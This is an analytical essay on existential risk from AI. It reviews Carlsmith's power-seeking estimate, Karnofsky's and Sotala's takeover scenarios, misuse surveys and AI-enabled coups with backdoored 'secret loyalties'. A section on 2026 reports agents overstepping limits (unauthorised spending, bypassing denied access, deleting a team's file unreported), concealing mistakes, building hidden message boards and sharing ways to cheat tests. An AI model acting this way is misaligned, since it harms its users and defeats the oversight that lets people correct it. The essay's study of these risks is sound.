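Killing 99.99% of people is not enough for extinction in RAND's pathogen example, but killing about 0.01% was enough for control in the Dutch example. The Observatory argues that once an AI system had control, it could cause extinction later by any means and take as long as it needed.

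One reply is that the RAND team set out to test extinction, not control. This defends the study but not every conclusion in Vermeer's article. He argues against shutting down AI development because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. If control is the more likely danger, the difficulty of killing everyone is a weak argument for continuing. Vermeer does support AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance.

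The Dutch example also leaves out that the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when German troops were already in the country and ready to occupy it. The figure of 1,150 doesn't include the soldiers who had died in the fighting. An AI system would need an equivalent of the German troops, such as robots or people willing to enforce its orders, so it would still have to meet some of Vermeer's requirements.

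The occupation also ended after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany, so losing control doesn't always lead to permanent disempowerment. But an AI system that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies.

The Observatory's argument also makes the four requirements less demanding. An AI system in control would no longer have to hide, and could force people to maintain its power stations until robots were ready to replace them. It might never need to aim for extinction, because permanent disempowerment doesn't require anyone to die.

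## Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

The RAND team left open why an AI system would turn against people. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took up that question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided one pathway to existential catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each, and arrived at a roughly 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070.

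In this pathway, AI systems with the wrong objectives seek power because it helps with almost any objective, and humanity permanently loses its power. Carlsmith thinks this is the most worrying kind of misalignment because the systems would resist attempts to stop them, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. A misaligned system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, so people have a better chance of noticing the problem and fixing it.

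### A lower bar than superintelligence

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They do agentic planning, meaning that they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they have strategic awareness, meaning that their model is good enough for them to recognize what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

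A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can plan but is not strategically aware, because its model of the world covers only the board. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it writes the plan to further some objective of its own.

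Unlike a superintelligence, an APS system only has to be better than the best people at some powerful set of tasks, so a system that made plans and was brilliant at hacking and persuasion could qualify even if it misread simple pictures. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low standard. He thinks a system probably has to meet it to be dangerous, but he doesn't think every system that meets it is dangerous, even in large numbers.

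Carlsmith's 5% estimate is hard to apply to AI short of superintelligence because it covers every system above his capability threshold, including superintelligence, and he doesn't say how much of the risk comes from the weaker systems. Some of his background argument is explicitly about agents "much more intelligent than humans". The risk from systems short of superintelligence could therefore be much lower than 5%.

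### Six steps to 5%

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
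| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 80% for incentives allows for a world that runs mostly on specialised tools. Translating a document, for example, doesn't seem to require a system that makes plans. Carlsmith still expects developers to build planners, because planning is useful for many jobs and because training may produce it even if nobody wants it.

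The 40% for the difficulty of alignment is probably the most disputed figure. Developers using current methods search for a system that performs well on some measure of its behaviour, but they don't directly control its objectives or understand them. A system could score well and still have objectives that lead it to seek power later. But a system only has to be safe in the situations that arise in use. Developers can also penalise power-seeking whenever they see it in training, and they have commercial and legal reasons not to release a product that might act against its users.

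The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth step, in 2021 prices, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but only a sixteenth of one estimate Carlsmith cites for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. He therefore gives people a 60% chance of containing the problem even after AI systems have done that much damage.

Carlsmith finally allows a 5% chance that AI systems would create a good future after taking over. He doesn't think people have a permanent right to rule over AI, and he accepts that sharing power with it may eventually be right. He worries that people could lose control before they had chosen to give it up.

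### How the result changes with the inputs

Anyone who disagrees with a step can put in a different number. Two changes show how much difference this makes.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| APS systems are certain to become possible (step 1 at 100%) | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment is much less likely (step 5 at 10%) | 1.3% |
| Both changes | 2.0% |

There is a strong case for raising the probability of the first step. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, one of the powerful tasks on Carlsmith's list. Carlsmith also requires a system to automate its tasks almost completely, which OpenAI's research agents don't yet do. But a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build an APS system in the 44 years left until 2070 would be hard to defend.

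The obstacles that the RAND team found are mainly obstacles to killing everyone, which AI wouldn't have to do to disempower humanity. They therefore give little reason for lowering the probability of Carlsmith's fifth step, disempowerment.

Changing only one figure can be misleading. Carlsmith set the third step as low as 40% partly because researchers might have 50 years to learn how to align AI. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had much less time, so a reader who raises the first step to 100% should probably raise the third as well. With the first at 100% and the third at 60%, the result is 11.9%.

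In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't say in his note which steps he changed. Even if he had become certain of the first step, his original figures for the others would have given only 7.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one of those too.

Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the six steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. Because the range is fortyfold, the calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for estimating the risk.

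### Many copies no cleverer than people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could disempower humanity through sheer numbers even if they were no cleverer than people.

He imagines that around 2036 a company builds an AI system that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ calculations to train it and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run one copy, so the computing power used for training could run a copy for

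10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers until there were billions of them. The company could also trade numbers for speed. If the cost rose in proportion, it could run 30 million copies at ten times the speed.

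The figures come from a forecast that estimates the computing needs of future AI partly from the human brain, and they could be badly wrong. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, the company could run only three million copies. That is still more than the number of people in the US armed forces, but too few to rival humanity.

The argument also depends on somebody running all those copies. Karnofsky expects companies to do so because it would be profitable. He thinks restraint would bring a different danger, because if people kept human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, a single system that escaped would have plenty of other computers to copy itself onto.

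Karnofsky assumes in his post that the copies want to overthrow humanity and that they cooperate, and he asks what would happen next. His argument therefore supports Carlsmith's fifth step but not the third or fourth.

An AI system could also do enormous damage without being able to take over the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough for complete world domination, from a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. He takes the first term from Bostrom.

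Kaj Sotala, an AI risk researcher, argues that neither requires superintelligence. A system would need only certain "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. How capable it would have to be depends on how strong the defences are. He points out that a person of ordinary human intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

A system might try to take over before it has a decisive advantage if it expects its chances to get worse. For example, if it has a 5% chance of taking over now and expects a rival AI to take over next year, waiting would leave it with almost no chance. In Sotala's scenario of "desperate AIs", several fairly weak systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

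An attack that killed ten million people would be a global catastrophe but not, by itself, an existential one. Sotala suggests that it could still contribute to an existential catastrophe by weakening institutions and making cooperation harder, so that people handle the next uncontrolled system worse. In that case, the weak AI systems would be a risk factor for existential catastrophe.

### Infrastructure, rival systems and early warnings

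Karnofsky responds to the objection that AI depends on machines that people run and can switch off. He argues that AI systems could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent buildings and computers for them. They might also keep using a company's own computers while appearing to work for the company. Once the AI systems had a base with enough weapons or human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

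The reply is weakest for the early stages. Carlsmith notes that factories and laboratories are hard to hide and that a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. Until robots can maintain the computers and power stations, an AI system would need a great many people to cooperate, and any of them could report it. The RAND team also identified this dependence on human maintenance. Carlsmith expects the obstacle to shrink as people automate more of the economy, because automated equipment is easier for an AI system to take over than equipment that needs human workers.

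Humanity can lose its power to AI without any single system winning. Carlsmith accepts that misaligned systems would compete with each other, which might keep them in check, and that people would have well-behaved AI to help them. But he observes that chimpanzees have no say in how people run the world, even though no one person or country rules it. Karnofsky adds that a balance of power between companies or countries doesn't help if their AI systems side with one another against people.

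How much protection rival systems offer depends on whether their failures have a common cause. Suppose ten developers each release a system with a 30% chance of seeking power. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten systems seek power is about six in a million. If all ten rely on the same training method and that method is the problem, the chance could be close to 30%.

People might also notice misbehaviour early and correct it, which is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for giving the fourth step a probability below 100%. Weak systems are bad at predicting when people will catch them, so some should get caught and provide what he calls warning shots. There is also precedent for restraint, since countries have cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents and nearly everyone has refrained from cloning humans.

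But a warning doesn't solve the problem. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will catch, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, has a related precondition, that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Chupilkin found that models rated themselves less willing to start a war when told that it was an alignment test, which shows that this kind of information can change a model's answers.

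Some developers might also carry on despite the warnings. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. The world is still warming, although a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and a consensus began to form in the 1980s. Karnofsky expects some warning signs too, but notes that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly once the rebels think they can win.

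### One chain or several routes

Multiplying six cautious estimates can make a risk look smaller than it is, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. By Carlsmith's fifth step, for example, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everything governments and companies did to prevent it. In that world, governments and companies have proved worse at controlling AI than they seem today, so they are more likely to fail again.

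Carlsmith tested his estimate by cutting the argument to three steps:

65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 4.6%

This is close to his original answer, but it isn't a strong check, because he tried to keep his probabilities consistent and had grown used to thinking in six steps. He also replies that a shorter argument can leave out steps that still have to happen, since some events need many things to go wrong.

The catastrophe could also happen without every step being true. Somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second step, or a system that falls short of the APS criteria might seek power. Carlsmith therefore accepts that, if his probabilities are right, their product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, and says he would add a percentage point or two. Even with that addition, the estimate excludes catastrophes caused by people using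 AI to seize power or by misaligned systems that don't seek power.

Sotala builds his analysis around these alternatives. He thinks that a single detailed story, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over, can fairly be criticized for needing too many details to come true. Developers might instead release a system deliberately, for profit or because they trust it. Even a system that officially only advised a company could gain control if its advice had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

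Adding up the routes creates the opposite error, because the same event can belong to more than one of them. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage and points out that they can happen together. An AI system that had gradually acquired power might also find a way to become much more capable. If each of the four had a 30% chance, simply adding them would give an impossible 120%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

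1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

and if all four happened only when alignment failed in the same way, it could be as low as 30%. A longer list of routes therefore raises the estimate only as far as the new routes could happen when the old ones don't.

This dispute matters less for Carlsmith's argument than for most scenarios, because his steps are broad. They don't require one dominant AI, a sudden jump in capability or a system that improves itself. The fifth step, for instance, includes takeovers by one system or by thousands, through violence or trade. The number of steps is a poor measure of how demanding the argument is unless one also considers how much each step allows.

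### How AI agents misbehaved in 2026

Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that people should be very worried if early AI agents lied, broke out of contained environments, gained unauthorised access to resources or tampered with their rewards, and by late 2026 developers had seen all four of these behaviours.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI started a public list of cases of misbehavior by its models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 by mid-October. One model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission, after reasoning that the owner had "effectively abandoned" the funds. Another downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had denied it access. Both models went ahead even though their written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical.

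Other incidents involved notes that could influence a model's later behaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that during training an unreleased version of Astra wrote notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints and to feel "no obligation to be subservient". OpenAI found 27 such cases. An earlier model repeatedly left itself notes about concealing mistakes or misaligned behaviour.

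Agents also set up unauthorised ways to communicate. According to Scientific American, they used one of OpenAI's internal systems as a message board for weeks, and when the company deleted the board, they created another and went back to working together. Fortune (2026) reports that they turned a public wiki into a second message board, where they exchanged tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests.

In a weak sense, some of this behavior is already power-seeking. The agents took money, access and information because these helped with something else, and the new message board restored an advantage that OpenAI had tried to remove. But the advantages were small, and most served the task the agents were working on. Carlsmith's argument depends on systems pursuing power on a far larger scale and keeping it against human opposition. The notes about subservience come closest to a lasting change, but they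 aren't yet an attempt to take anything. Better evidence would be an agent that collected far more money or computing power than its task required, kept it after the task ended and tried to stop people from taking it back.

Much of the cheating also has a simpler explanation. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that OpenAI's automated graders failed to spot successful cheats in earlier training and so rewarded them. If so, the models would have learned to pass tests by any available means, but not to seek power more generally.

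This explanation is only partly reassuring. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic found, in research from August, that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A flaw in the grading could therefore cause more general misalignment. That would also be an example of the concern in Carlsmith's third step, that developers reward behaviour that looks good and get objectives they didn't intend.

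The incidents don't show how common such conduct is. OpenAI's reporting is voluntary, and a separate catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of its 44 cases, 25 involve both deception and an agent knowingly going beyond its task. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who objects that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. At Meta, for example, a mistake in setting up a test gave a model internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company.

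The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, allows a fairer comparison because it gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. This was careless and perhaps dishonest, but it gave the agent no power over anyone.

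| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The low scores are evidence against the view that capable agents will inevitably cheat, and therefore against a high probability for Carlsmith's third step. The wide spread in scores also suggests that developers do not all fail in the same way, which slightly supports the hope that some AI systems will help to restrain others.

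But even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million similar tasks. A low score might also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests or to cheat less visibly. A developer that wants to save money can still choose a model from the bottom of the table, and Carlsmith expects this sort of uneven caution.

Agents that behave well alone may not do so in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

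Vaid's agents copied a useful trick from one another, which is relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AI systems could act together. Copying a trick takes much less coordination than agreeing on a secret plan against humanity. But it means that bad conduct in one copy can spread to many others without any plan, and catching the first cheat may come too late to stop the spread.

None of the incidents comes near the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step. Amodei estimates that even the hijacked internet he fears would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's slowness to notice what its agents had done is more troubling for that step, because early warnings can't prompt a correction until somebody sees them. The four cases it published in mid-October all dated from June, and it had discovered three of them only in August or September, even though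 these agents were not especially good at hiding.

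## Misuse of AI by people, and coups carried out with AI

In Carlsmith's pathway, AI systems take power against the wishes of the people who built them, but a catastrophe could also happen because AI does what somebody wants. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) surveys catastrophes of this second kind and concludes that war is the most dangerous. Martin thinks a worldwide totalitarian state is less plausible, because that would seem to take either overwhelming force or extremely effective persuasion. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a route that could start in one country, where a small group seizes power by using AI in place of human supporters.

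### What counts as misuse

Martin wrote his overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies the worst outcomes AI might bring about. He classes a catastrophe as misuse if its main cause is what people decide to do with AI, for example if a dictator's drones obey an order to fire on protesters. He classes it as an accident if an AI system clearly defies its operators, as it would if the drones ignored the dictator and seized the palace for themselves.

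Misuse in Martin's sense doesn't have to be malicious. If hospitals buy a cheap diagnostic system that nobody has tested properly, and patients die because of its mistakes, he counts that as misuse, because developers could have caught the problem with existing methods. His category is therefore far wider than Hendrycks and colleagues' "malicious use", and includes much of what they blame on competition and careless organisations.

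He accepts that the boundary is blurry. Almost nobody wants an existential catastrophe, so bad decisions play some part in nearly every scenario, including those in which AI rebels. He keeps the distinction mainly because technical fixes do less to prevent misuse. For example, training a model to obey its owner doesn't stop the owner from misusing it.

"Transformative AI" is AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society. Martin includes two kinds, neither of which has to be superintelligent. One is Carlsmith's APS system, which makes plans and understands what it could gain from power. The other is a tool that matches or exceeds people at specific dangerous tasks, such as designing weapons, but isn't a general agent and can't replace human control on its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* adds that many of the most dangerous capabilities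 may arrive before full transformative AI.

### Thirteen scenarios from a survey

Martin started from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), which he dates to 2019 although they ran it in August 2020. Of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they approached, 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control, and the remaining two were war and misuse.

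The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios 50% between them, which leaves 50% for war, misuse and everything else. "Other" had the highest median of any option, at 20%, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had never been made public. Martin wrote a version of every scenario the survey raised, including these.

The survey is weak evidence about which scenarios are likely. The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but individual respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one of them, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey also defined an AI catastrophe so broadly that, as a commenter on the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out, the definition technically included a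 nuclear war that better AI would have prevented.

Martin sorts his scenarios by outcome. In the war group, AI causes or worsens a conflict. In the totalitarian group, it helps people with bad values gain absolute control over most or all of humanity. In the decay group, it makes civilisation more fragile without a decisive war or takeover. He sets aside a fourth group of futures that look pleasant but fall far short of what was possible, for example because they contain suffering AI systems.

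Martin sorts outcomes by whether humanity dies out and, if not, whether a stable social order permanently holds it back. This leaves out a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

He scores each scenario out of 10 for plausibility and for severity, where a severity of 10 means certain existential catastrophe.

| Group | Scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | The United States and China fight over Taiwan with weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
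| War | A fault in an automated monitoring system leads to nuclear war | 5 | 7 |
| Totalitarianism | China becomes totalitarian and conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| Totalitarianism | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade and AI propaganda | 3 | 5 |
| Totalitarianism | Emergency surveillance in democracies becomes permanent | 3 | 4 |
| Totalitarianism | Automation leaves most people without work or political influence | 6 | 4 |
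| Totalitarianism | A company secretly builds an obedient superintelligence and takes over | 3 | 4 |
| Decay | Companies fill society with unreliable AI | 7 | 2 |
| Decay | One reckless company dominates AI and escapes regulation | 6 | 3 |
| Decay | A cyberattack brings down a heavily automated economy | 4 | 4 |
| Decay | Addictive AI entertainment displaces ordinary life | 3 | 4 |
| Decay | AI propaganda spreads ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
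| Decay | Terrorists get cheap weapons of mass destruction | 5 | 8 |

The plausibility scores only rank the scenarios, so a 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance. They are based on intuition and apply to a world 10 to 20 years ahead in which AI has improved gradually and mostly does what its operators want. On the same scale, Martin gives one kind of takeover by misaligned AI about a 4.

Martin considers war the biggest threat because past wars have often put new technology to destructive use, and because it is fairly clear how a war could kill enormous numbers of people. His own scores don't entirely support this, since he rates the terrorism scenario as equally plausible to the accidental nuclear war and more severe. He accepts that the terrorism scenario may be comparable to the war scenarios. Both would also have to overcome the obstacles to killing everyone that the RAND team found.

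Only one scenario explicitly includes a superintelligence, but the ones that depend on propaganda may require it too. Martin suspects that AI might need to be superintelligent to overcome the normal limits of psychological manipulation. If so, we can learn little about weaker systems from the scenario in which a totalitarian ideology spreads. The problem with the conquest scenario is that China would need a lead large enough to be confident of winning a nuclear war, which Martin compares to being more than a century ahead in military technology.

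### Why autocrats need other people

A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials to arrest the opposition, guard the television stations and collect taxes, and these people can refuse.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag out the lawmakers. The commanders didn't do so, and the lawmakers voted against martial law within hours.

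A few refusals can be enough. If a plotter needs 20 commanders and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

During a coup, commanders watch one another and try to end up on the winning side, so plotters work to make success look certain. But somebody who doubts the plan can leak it beforehand. After a successful coup, the new rulers still depend on people who might strike, desert or quietly ignore instructions.

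AI could remove this check. If copies of one model did the work of all 20 commanders, they would probably all obey or all refuse, so the plotter would need to secure only one model's loyalty. Davidson and colleagues argue that a very small group, or even one person, could then carry out a coup, including in an established democracy.

### Three ways to make AI serve a coup

The most straightforward way to carry out a coup with AI is to build AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with systems that follow the chain of command, perhaps arguing, reasonably, that machines are cheaper and spare lives. Human soldiers often swear to defend a constitution and may refuse an illegal order, but a machine will refuse only if its makers designed it to. The leader need not be plotting a coup at the start. They could automate the army for ordinary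 military reasons and realize only later that no one was left who might refuse an illegal order.

Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. Somebody at an AI company could train a model that behaves normally in tests but secretly serves that person. If the company then used the model to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Eventually the army might buy robots that had passed every security check but would still turn on the government when that person gave the order.

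There is some evidence that building a secret loyalty into an AI model is technically possible. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. However, a date is a very simple trigger. A useful secret loyalty would have to work in situations the model's creator hadn't foreseen, which is harder to train and might leave more traces for an auditor to find.

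A group could also have exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. If those systems were superb at hacking, strategy and weapons design, the group could build up its power before anyone else understood what was happening. A lead of a few months gives a bigger advantage when AI improves quickly. Davidson came to AI-enabled coups from research on how quickly AI might improve, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

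Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, a mild example of exclusive access. The companies told the government about them, but people with worse intentions could have kept them secret.

These methods work well together. A company insider with exclusive access could plant hidden loyalties, use them to take power, and then govern with openly loyal AI.

### How much AI a coup would take

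Davidson and colleagues assume AI that matches or surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. This is well short of superintelligence, since the AI could be mediocre at most other things. By late 2026, developers were already worried about systems that could hack at this level, though hacking ability alone isn't enough to run a country.

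The assumption about deployment is at least as important. The first two methods require the armed forces and government to rely on AI so heavily that it can act without human cooperation. The Pentagon's planned command for autonomous warfare doesn't show that the United States intends to go that far. But a plotter might not need a fully automated army. Past coups have succeeded with a small part of the armed forces because the rest stayed in their barracks.

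Governments can make a coup harder without limiting what AI can do. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that secretly loyal AI from one company can't control all of them. They also recommend that AI developers audit models for secret loyalties and enforce rules against using AI for a coup. A model that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. However, somebody would have to decide which orders are illegal, and a leader might be able to retrain the model.

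The plotter also has to trust the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues on the forum LessWrong that a person who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotter must give them control of weapons and can't easily use other people to watch them. The incidents of 2026, in which agents ignored restrictions and concealed mistakes, suggest that a careful plotter would hesitate, but people who attempt coups already accept enormous risks. If the reader is right, estimates of Carlsmith's power-seeking risk should include cases in which a human gave the AI the opportunity to seize power.

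### When a coup becomes an existential catastrophe

None of the hundreds of coups attempted since 1950 was an existential catastrophe. For a coup to be one, the new rulers would have to control the world, or at least leave nobody outside their control who could challenge them. Their rule would also have to become permanent, a condition known as lock-in.

Permanence is a very high standard. If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, then

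chance of surviving *t* years = (1 − *p*)ᵗ

With a 2% annual chance of falling, a regime has about a 13% chance of lasting a century and a two-in-a-billion chance of lasting a thousand years. For it to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its annual chance of falling would have to be about 0.007%, nearly 300 times lower. The case for lock-in therefore depends on AI removing almost every cause of collapse.

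One cause is succession, because dictators die and their successors often want something different. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for more than 35 years, but Spaniards voted in free elections less than two years after his death. Martin replies that life extension could keep a ruler in power far longer than has ever been possible. A ruler could also leave instructions to AI systems, which don't age and can check their copies for changes. But no instructions cover everything, so over the centuries the AI would have to make more and more decisions for itself. The regime might survive this way, but it would hardly still be under the ruler's control.

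Other countries are a more serious obstacle. Martin expects technology to spread and rivals to catch up, and he notes that no state has ever come close to totalitarian rule over the whole world. In 2026, the leading American AI companies were rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard for any one group to stay ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, imagine AI researchers achieving decades of progress in a few months, which could make even a short lead decisive.

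Most of humanity could also lose its say without world conquest or a world government, if coups in several powerful countries produced dictatorships that left one another alone. But those dictatorships would still be rivals, and a war or an alliance with dissidents could bring one of them down.

The historical record seems to count strongly against lock-in. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union 69. The usual reply is that these regimes depended on people in ways that an automated one would not. The podcast episode *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* argues more broadly that the Industrial Revolution helped democracies to dominate because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. If AI does the work instead, a government loses less by oppressing its citizens.

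This reply is persuasive about revolts, strikes and military defections, but a regime can also fall because members of its ruling group turn on one another or because the AI fails. Martin points out that a centralised system is fragile and vulnerable to corruption from within. He also expects some resistance to survive under any regime, though small groups of dissidents might achieve very little against an automated police force.

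AI could plausibly make dictatorships last much longer, but the argument that one would last forever is much weaker. A regime that eventually fell could still cause an existential catastrophe if it had already done something irreversible, such as starting a war from which humanity never recovered or handing control to AI.

### Safety measures that concentrate power

Some measures against other AI risks could make a coup easier. If governments fear that terrorists will use AI to make pathogens, they may restrict the best models to a few trusted organisations. That would leave fewer people able to misuse the models, but it would give those organisations the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Martin describes a related danger in his surveillance scenario, where democracies begin mass surveillance in response to real attacks and never end it.

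*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, objects to safety measures that reduce competition between AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a select few. It also warns against giving more control to an AI that people believe to be good. It treats rule by AI or by a few unelected people as a bad future even if everyone is materially well off, and such a future fits the definition of permanent disempowerment. The post accepts restrictions if they are narrow and address specific, measurable risks.

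Narrow rules make sense where they are possible. A filter that stops a model from helping with a dangerous virus gives the model's owner little political power, whereas a rule that lets only the government use the model could give the government a great deal. But waiting until a risk can be measured can mean acting too late. Even the largest laboratory trial of AI help with biology couldn't rule out a substantial effect, so it could easily have missed a serious danger.

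Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the strongest AI systems among several parties that can check one another. A company could give a legislature, the courts and independent auditors access to the same AI as the president without releasing it to everyone. This would reduce any one group's advantage while keeping dangerous tools away from most terrorists. But it would also give more people a chance to leak or steal the model, and would offer little protection where the president already controls the legislature and the courts.

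## Bucknall, Dori-Hacohen and Kasirzadeh on harms that add up

The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe require AI that rivals top human experts. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that much weaker AI already in use, such as the software that selects what people see on social media, makes existential catastrophes from other causes more likely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that moderate harms from AI could themselves add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, later published the paper in *Philosophical Studies*.

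### How existing AI could make other disasters more likely

Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen presented their paper in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They treat existing AI, and AI that developers have a clear path to building, as a risk factor for dangers that other researchers had already identified, such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

For example, they describe causal chains by which rivalry between countries might lead to nuclear war, and social media might lead to a badly handled pandemic.

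| Chain | Link | Support that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Governments see AI as a contest for power | Good: China's 2017 plan for AI, and a US commission's warning that American technological dominance is under threat |
| Power | The contest becomes an arms race, so governments cooperate less and neglect safety | Weak: they say that some of this is already happening but cite little evidence |
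| Power | The arms race leads to a nuclear attack | Weak: they present it as a possibility and refer readers to specialist studies |
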